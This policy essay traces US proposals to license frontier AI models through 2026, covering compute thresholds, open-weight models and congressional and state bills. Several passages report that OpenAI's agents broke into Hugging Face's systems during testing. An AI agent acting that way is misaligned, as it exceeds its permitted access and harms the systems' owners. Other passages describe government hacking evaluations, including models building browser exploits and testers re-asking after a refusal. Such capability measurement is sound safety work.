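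Sara Hooker, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* with 23 others, later became a prominent critic of compute thresholds. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), she argued that the relationship between computation and risk was changing rapidly, and that hard-coded thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler replied that her criticism neglected the thresholds' purpose. Their reply is fair if a threshold is used to select models for further testing, but a threshold is of little use for this if it misses most of the models worth testing.

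### How far open models trail closed ones

How much it matters that a threshold missed open models depends partly on how far they trail the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The difference was 8 points on Epoch's index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about as far apart.

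The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot easily train for, and found that the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, pointed out that Epoch AI's index uses simple, standardised setups, whereas developers train their models to work with more elaborate software. It is not obvious whether this favours open or closed models.

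The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap between open and closed models only in hacking. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put that gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier.

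AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier. AISI considered this weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks. The networks also had no defenders. Safeguards were barely an obstacle in any of the tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers asked again.

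Other measurements give similar results. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking ability at 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3. The two estimates are based on different tests, so they do not show that the gap has widened again.

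NTIA had hoped the lag between closed and open models would give the government time to respond to a new danger. On these estimates, the government would have had roughly half a year to respond to a new hacking danger. AISI also cautioned that its results did not show whether open models would match the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

### Would a capability threshold catch more?

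A threshold set at GPT-4's level of ability would now cover many open models. GPT-4 scored about 126 on Epoch AI's index when it came out. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 146, and Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored about 152, slightly more than GPT-5. A threshold set at GPT-4's training compute would have missed DeepSeek-V3.2, which used roughly a fifth as much.

But Altman did not want licences for models as capable as GPT-4, and Anderljung and colleagues thought no model of 2023 posed a severe risk to public safety. The ability to do serious harm is therefore a better test of which models their proposals would have covered. There is now substantial evidence of this ability in hacking. Programmers often publish a fix for a security flaw some time before users receive the update. In a report of October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could use published fixes for the Firefox browser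 to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

Whether this would have required a licence depends on the rule's wording. Anderljung and colleagues had in mind unprecedented hacking abilities that could cause catastrophic harm. An attack on unpatched browsers could hurt many people, but skilled attackers already build such attacks, and closed models could do more. A strict regulator might still have decided that GLM-5.3 had both severe risks and safe uses, and allowed it only as a hosted service. The evidence on hacking cannot show whether these models could help someone make a biological weapon, and AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results.

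The outcome of a capability test also depends on how much computation the tester uses to run the model, because a model can often solve harder problems with more time to reason or more attempts. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), all existing compute thresholds count only computation used in training. AISI estimated that one long run against a simulated network cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open one. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with the open model for the price of one with the closed model, although extra attempts do not help if the model cannot do a necessary step.

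Developers can also keep a capable model below a compute threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of another, or training on a stronger model's answers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) made the related criticism that thresholds based on the size of the training run reveal little about what happens when people adapt and redistribute smaller models on their own computers. A capability test could identify some of these models, but only if someone were required to test them.

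That duty needs its own trigger, and it is hard to think of a practical one that does not involve computation. The regulator could require tests of every model above 10^24 FLOP, and licences only for models that showed dangerous abilities. This would have covered all six models in the table without requiring licences for the harmless ones. Heim and Koessler recommended a similar approach with a much higher threshold. At 2023 prices, 10^24 FLOP cost about $1 million, so fairly small companies would have to be able to afford the tests.

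Anderljung and colleagues also mentioned the possibility of covering only models more capable than any already shown to be safe. This threshold would rise as regulators learned more, and most open models would fall below it as long as they trailed closed ones. However, tests of a hosted model with its safeguards in place would not show that an equally capable open model was safe, so regulators would need separate reference models for open releases.

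Whichever measure sets the threshold, defenders of open release object to what the commentator in AI Frontiers called a "regulatory cliff". A developer just below the threshold has few duties, while one just above it may face uncertain liability with no clear way to comply. This is a bigger problem for open developers, who cannot adjust a model's safeguards after release. A developer might deliberately stop training just below the threshold. Requiring tests before licensing would make the change more gradual, since a developer crossing the first threshold would face only the tests.

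### Models published abroad

Four of the six models in the table come from Chinese companies: Qwen3-235B from Alibaba, DeepSeek-V3.2 from DeepSeek, GLM-4.7 from Z.ai and Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot. An American licensing authority could not have stopped these companies from publishing weights in China or forced them to submit their models for testing first.

The United States could have regulated what Americans did with a foreign model's weights, for instance by requiring a licence to sell access to the model domestically. Like revoking a licence, this would have deterred most businesses but not people who ran private copies.

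A foreign developer might never apply for a licence, but an American cloud company could apply in its place. A regulator could download the model and test it, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. Checking the training computation would be harder, because the weights show how many parameters a model has but not how many tokens its developer used to train it. Epoch AI lists no computation estimate for GLM-5, GLM-5.1 or Kimi K2.6. A capability threshold would therefore be easier to apply to foreign open models than a compute threshold, although the tests would come after publication.

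Opponents of licensing infer that restricting American releases would achieve little, because users who wanted an open model would take a Chinese one, possibly with weaker safeguards. American developers would then lose influence over how open models work. Opponents can also point to Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that systems that stop one attack can then stop millions more.

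Supporters of restrictions use the same facts to argue against release. If foreign open models are still months behind, publishing a leading American model would give everyone abilities they could not yet download from China. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thought Delangue's claim was overstated because criminals can change tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can. He said the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities at all.

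How much a release adds depends on what people can already download. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, published in August 2025, scored about 141 on Epoch AI's index, while Alibaba's open Qwen3-235B, released eleven days earlier, scored about 146. Refusing OpenAI a licence would probably have prevented very little harm. By contrast, GPT-5.5 scored about 158 in April 2026, three days after Kimi K2.6 came out at about 152. Publishing GPT-5.5's weights would have advanced the best open model by several months. The opponents' argument is therefore strong for American models no better than open Chinese ones, but much weaker for the most capable models, which the licensing proposals mainly targeted.

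A licence could preserve that lead only while foreign developers stayed behind or kept their best models private. Anderljung and colleagues hoped that allied countries would eventually agree on common rules, and that countries leading in AI might share its benefits with others in return for help limiting dangerous models. China already regulates both open and closed AI services, but Özcan and colleagues found that its 2023 rules dealt mainly with matters such as content control and intellectual property. But an early draft of a Chinese AI law listed training computation among the criteria for "critical AI", which would need stronger security. Heim and Koessler cited the draft as evidence that compute thresholds were spreading, though it did not commit the Chinese government to anything.

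## Why no licensing scheme was enacted

Blumenthal and Hawley never chose a threshold. In September 2023 Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, but the two senators seem never to have turned the framework's licensing clause into a bill. The nearest they came was S. 2938, two years later, which would have officials test advanced models and then recommend licensing requirements. Congress did not vote on the framework, so nobody had to give a reason for opposing it, which makes its failure hard to explain.

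### The Insight Forums and the roadmap

Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader of the Senate, had his own plan. On 13 September 2023, the day after Blumenthal's third hearing, he held the first of nine private "AI Insight Forums", where senators met company heads, researchers and campaigners. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) recalled in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that they had asked him to hold public hearings instead. They thought the forums gave technology executives extraordinary access and kept the press from checking what the executives told senators.

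Schumer, fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young published the results as a policy roadmap in May 2024. Its most prominent recommendation was to spend money on developing AI and on safeguards. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, an Associated Press story from November 2026, put the sum at $32 billion or more.

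Eight months after the framework, the Senate's leaders were still treating both licensing and published weights as subjects for research. The roadmap asked Senate committees to work out when the government should require an evaluation before deployment, to consider rules based on a model's capabilities, and to study the effects of different ways of releasing a model, from fully closed to fully open.

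Much milder bills failed in the same period. Hickok and Rotenberg listed bipartisan proposals on deceptive AI in elections, political advertising, high-risk systems and personal data. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg thought his secrecy had contributed, because the public had heard little about why new laws were needed. He had ignored their advice, which gave them a reason to blame him, and it is hard to know whether open hearings would have changed any votes. Blumenthal's hearings were public, and his framework also failed.

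### A licence with room for open release

In April 2024, a month before the roadmap, four other senators, Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King, sent Schumer's group a plan that did include licences. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and dealt only with biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. Developers would have to tell an oversight body when they were building such a model, and would need a licence to release it. The senators had not decided whether that body should be a new agency, an existing department or a committee of several departments.

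They answered the question the framework had avoided by proposing tiers of licences that would determine how widely a developer could share its model. A low-risk model might get a licence for open release, while a riskier one might get a licence only for vetted customers or limited public use. These tiers are close to the four levels of risk that Anderljung and colleagues had sketched, and they are the clearest evidence that not all senators who wanted licences wanted to end open release.

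The roadmap did not take up the plan. In December 2024 Romney and his allies introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models before deployment. The bill lapsed because that Congress had about two weeks left and Romney was retiring. Its sponsors can hardly have expected it to pass, and probably wanted to leave a text for someone else to use.

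### Newsom's reasons for the SB 1047 veto

California offers better evidence about motives because its governor, Gavin Newsom, had to explain his veto of SB 1047. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and he vetoed it on 29 September. It would have required outside audits and created a state Board of Frontier Models, but it would not have required licences, so the veto shows only how a governor treated a measure weaker than licensing.

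A California State Assembly committee analysis quotes Newsom agreeing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before protecting the public. But he objected to the bill, mainly because of its criteria for which models to regulate. The bill applied to the largest and most expensive models, and he thought this focus could give people a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The criteria also did not include whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

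These objections concern a compute threshold, and they would have applied to most of the licensing proposals too. Meta, venture capitalists and several California Democrats in Congress had warned that SB 1047 would damage open models, and legislators had already rewritten the shutdown duty in response. Newsom may well have listened to these critics, but he did not give harm to open models as a reason for the veto.

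OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should make such rules. This was consistent with Altman's 2023 Senate testimony, but a federal licence had come no closer to being enacted since then.

### The change of administration and Altman's second hearing

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, contrasts 2023, when OpenAI advocated licences, with a later period when the federal government worried about overregulation and opposed state laws on frontier AI.

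Altman told Graham in 2023 that powerful models should need a licence, but his position had changed by the time he appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the committee, asked how harmful it would be to the AI race if America followed the European Union and created a heavy-handed process of prior approval. Altman said it would be "disastrous".

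Altman did reverse his position, but by less than it seems. Cruz had called the system heavy-handed before asking about it, and he did not ask about Altman's actual proposal, a licence limited to a few models above a high threshold. The comparison was also inaccurate, since the European AI Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to get approval before release. But Altman could have drawn that distinction, and instead he said that he could accept a single light-touch federal framework.

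For much of 2025, Congress argued about whether to stop states from regulating AI. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938 in September. No committee appears to have voted on it in the year that followed.

### The Senate negotiations of September 2026

Then OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and in September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. Solender (2026) observed in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the parties now cooperate on major laws mostly after a crisis, citing the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws that followed the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. If the lack of a crisis had been the only obstacle to a licensing law, these events could have removed it.

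Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938. They wrote that the hacking incidents had removed any lingering doubts about what AI agents could do, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

A second group of senators had more power over the timetable: Cruz, the Republican majority leader John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. WLRN reported that they were revising a bill Thune and Klobuchar had first introduced in November 2023. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bipartisan bill as early as the following week.

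Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarised what Reuters had learned from Senate aides and others close to the talks. The bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block the release of certain advanced models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. This power would have much the same effect as refusing a deployment licence, though the government would apparently have to act to stop a release.

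The senators could not agree on who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. Cruz had already cancelled a committee session on the bill before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said he was frustrated and that any committee vote would now have to come after the election.

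The House did not try to enact a licensing scheme. Its Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, said that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and members left for a six-week recess. Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world a hoax, and asked when an industry's leaders had ever requested regulation that would bankrupt them.

### The election and the new bills

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. AI seems to have mattered to voters. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of respondents in an exit poll said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. But the question combined the two subjects, and voters also passed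 more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres, so many may have been thinking about electricity bills.

Members of Congress were now writing bills of a kind that nobody had written in 2023. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described one of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, as a full licensing regime. The table compares the main proposals as they stood in early December.

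| Proposal | Who would examine the models | Could the government stop a release? | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Department of Energy | Only if the developer did not take part in the tests | Introduced September 2025; sponsors sought a vote a year later |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | No review before release | No, but the government could order a shutdown after an incident | In a House committee |
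| Frontier Act, revised (Trahan) | Licensed private organisations | Yes, if a model was dangerous, though without binding federal safety standards | First version introduced in July; revision outlined in November |
| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer, Lawler) | National Security Agency | Generally yes, until the developer followed the agency's recommendations | Introduced 10 November |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes | Discussion draft |
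| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent organisations | Yes, since every covered model would need approval | Announced around the start of December |
| National AI Charter Act (Jayapal) | Government testing facilities | Yes, for high-risk systems | Outline, not yet a bill |

Only Pramila Jayapal's outline would license companies as well as models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that a company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter, while a smaller one would apply to a new authority. Charters would last ten years. The outline does not define an AI company, so it is unclear whether a group of volunteers who published a model would need a charter.

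The American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with the option of another 30, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead, as American drug makers once could when regulators missed theirs. The rule is riskier for published weights, because the agency could not undo a release if it finished its review late.

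The AI Kill Switch Act is less of a threat to open models than its title suggests. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the bill would cover a system only if it had cost more than $100 million to train and an operator offering it to others had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A developer that gave its weights away might never earn that much, though a cloud company that sold access to the same model could. The bill might also not have covered the Hugging Face breach that prompted it, because the breach began inside a test of an unreleased model and the bill excludes incidents in structured testing.

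Under the MONITOR Act, an open-weight release would presumably need the same approval as a hosted service. Hashim and colleagues thought the SAFE AI Act was the strongest of the new proposals, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. The SAFE AI Act was also the only one of the three they compared that had sponsors from both parties.

None of these proposals had become law by early December. Lieu wanted Congress to pass his proposal before the session ended, and thought it could. But the bipartisan effort that Lau and colleagues described in the year-end defence bill was about exports of AI chips to China.

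### Approval without a statute

By then the executive branch had begun to influence releases without any new law. MeriTalk reported that, under the voluntary framework Trump ordered on 2 June 2026, developers could give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

In practice the companies may have had less choice. CNBC's July 2026 report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* cited two people who said officials were deciding which companies and agencies could use the newest models. OpenAI had restricted the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. A White House official denied that the administration approved releases. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nevertheless called the arrangement a de facto licensing system and pointed out that the administration had not published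 the framework.

There was no licensing law, so a company that declined to take part in the review would not have broken one. But Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that industry executives thought bypassing the review was risky, especially if someone later found a safety problem. A developer that depends on the government's goodwill may treat a request as an order. This gives officials some of the power of a licensing authority without the published standards or right of appeal that a statute would normally provide.

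The framework applies only to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. American open-weight models are exempt, so a company could apparently publish the most capable model in the world without submitting it for review first. The first working system of federal review did the opposite of what Howard had feared, since it put pressure only on companies that keep control of their models, not on those that release the weights. That is hard to justify on safety grounds unless open models stay well behind closed ones.

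### The missing tests

Anderljung and colleagues had said that regulators would need good tests before they could license anything. If the lack of tests had stopped Congress, officials would likely have mentioned it, and support for licensing would likely have grown as testing improved.

Amodei had raised the problem of testing with the Senate in 2023. The roadmap asked when evaluations would be warranted, and Newsom wanted stronger evidence. By 2026, government testers were regularly examining new models, and several bills would have let officials block a release. But the hacking incidents are a likelier reason for the new interest in blocking releases than progress in testing.

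The lack of tests was a good reason for caution in 2023, but it does not explain why negotiations failed in 2026. Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar disagreed over who should test the models, which assumes that testing was possible. Josh Gottheimer, who sponsored the National Security Agency bill, told an audience in November that private testing organisations lacked the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, while Schiff's bill would rely on such organisations. Nobody had settled what result should make a model fail, but a law can leave that to a regulator, as the SAFE AI Act would.

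### Other plans in the Senate and the White House

Another possibility is that the Senate's leaders preferred a different route. That would explain why both the framework and the Romney group's plan disappeared without a vote. Schumer controlled the Senate's timetable and put his effort into the forums. In 2026 Cruz controlled the committee's timetable and Johnson controlled the House's, and Hawley and Blumenthal could only write letters.

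This is the best-documented account of how the proposals failed, but it includes little about why the leaders wanted something else. Their reasons are harder to establish because the Senate has not released a full record of the private forums. One possible reason is that Schumer had promised bipartisan legislation, and many Republicans would have been hard to persuade to support a new federal regulator. This is inferred from the politics of the time, and Schumer is not known to have given it as a reason.

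Biden's order may have made a licence seem less urgent to individual senators, since companies had to report their test results from late 2023, but the evidence for this is only circumstantial. If the order had reduced the pressure for a licence, that pressure should have returned when Trump revoked it. S. 2938 was introduced eight months later, but the leaders of both chambers ignored it. Biden's officials had not presented the order as a substitute for legislation, and WFTV noted that they called on lawmakers to develop policies of their own.

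The voluntary system of 2026 is a second test of the idea, and it did not stop members of Congress from proposing licences. Hashim and colleagues described the MONITOR Act as, in effect, a way to formalise what the administration was already doing, so at least one senator seems to have modelled a bill on executive action.

### Industry and the defenders of open release

AI companies never had one position on licensing, so it is hard to test whether they blocked it by checking whether Congress acted once they changed their minds. OpenAI asked for licences in 2023, but Altman called prior approval disastrous in 2025. Amodei wanted compulsory tests from the start. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that on 30 November 2026 he published an outline of a law that would let the government block models that failed independent tests. He also suggested that a company might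 have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

Company heads who asked for rules in September 2026 did not persuade Republican leaders, which counts against the simplest version of the theory, that Congress does what the industry wants. But executives also gave politicians an easier option, which can make a law less likely even if the executives sincerely want one. On 29 September six of them signed an accord with Trump that relies on voluntary audits and internal controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

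Defenders of open release had clearer successes, but over the terms of rules rather than whether a licence existed. California's legislators softened SB 1047's shutdown requirement, and in 2024 NTIA advised against restricting published weights. The White House exempted American open models in 2026, although accounts of that decision describe a general wish to protect innovation without naming who asked for the exemption.

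No comparable evidence shows that open weights decided the outcome of the framework, the Romney group's plan, SB 1047 or the Senate talks of 2026. The Romney plan allowed for open release and was still not enacted. Politicians may have privately found licensing less attractive because of objections about open weights, but they mostly gave other reasons in public.

### Competition with China

One of those reasons was competition with China. Officials who opposed licences cited it more often as the rivalry grew, which suggests that it changed the government's priorities. In 2025, Cruz framed his question to Altman around winning the race. Trump wrote in September 2026 that China's president had promised not to stand in the way of AI. A month later Scott Kupor, vice chair of the administration's new AI task force, argued that slowing down at home would not stop America's adversaries, according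 to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

Competition with China is probably the best-documented stated objection after January 2025. It explains less about 2023, when the Blumenthal-Hawley framework combined licences with export controls aimed at China. Hawley, who is among the senators most hostile to the Chinese government, kept pressing for official tests.

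Fear of China can be used to argue for restrictions as easily as against them. In late 2026 it was the main reason members of both parties wanted to limit chip sales, and it also led to the China FIREWALL Act, a bill that would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices. But starting in 2025, people who saw competition with China as an argument against regulation ran the executive branch and both chambers of Congress.

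### A Congress that passes few laws

The failure of licensing may need no special explanation. Most Senate legislation needs 60 votes, and Congress has struggled for years to agree on rules for privacy or social media. If that is why licensing failed, milder AI bills should have failed too, and they did. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of senators proposed only that certain companies disclose more, with the Federal Trade Commission enforcing the requirement (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). There is no sign that this bill had passed by December.

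Congress can still legislate on technology when the subject is narrow or the opponent is foreign. In 2024 it required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, and in 2025 it made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. A licensing scheme is a much larger undertaking. It needs a new regulator and a budget, and it raises a dispute about state laws that was a serious obstacle by itself. The Frontier Act as first introduced would have barred states from imposing new duties in several areas, while Trahan's revision would override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the change.

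Gridlock in Washington cannot explain why licensing also met resistance in the states, which pass many laws. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) reports more than 1,800 AI-related bills in 46 legislatures. California and New York both enacted laws on frontier models, but neither law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. State legislators may have doubted that a single state could run a licensing authority, or may have thought a weaker bill had a better chance after Newsom's veto.

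The new Congress will have more members who want binding rules. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, an Associated Press story from December 2026, found no consensus on which ideas should go into a final law or whether it should override state laws. Democrats will need at least four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House to override the veto.
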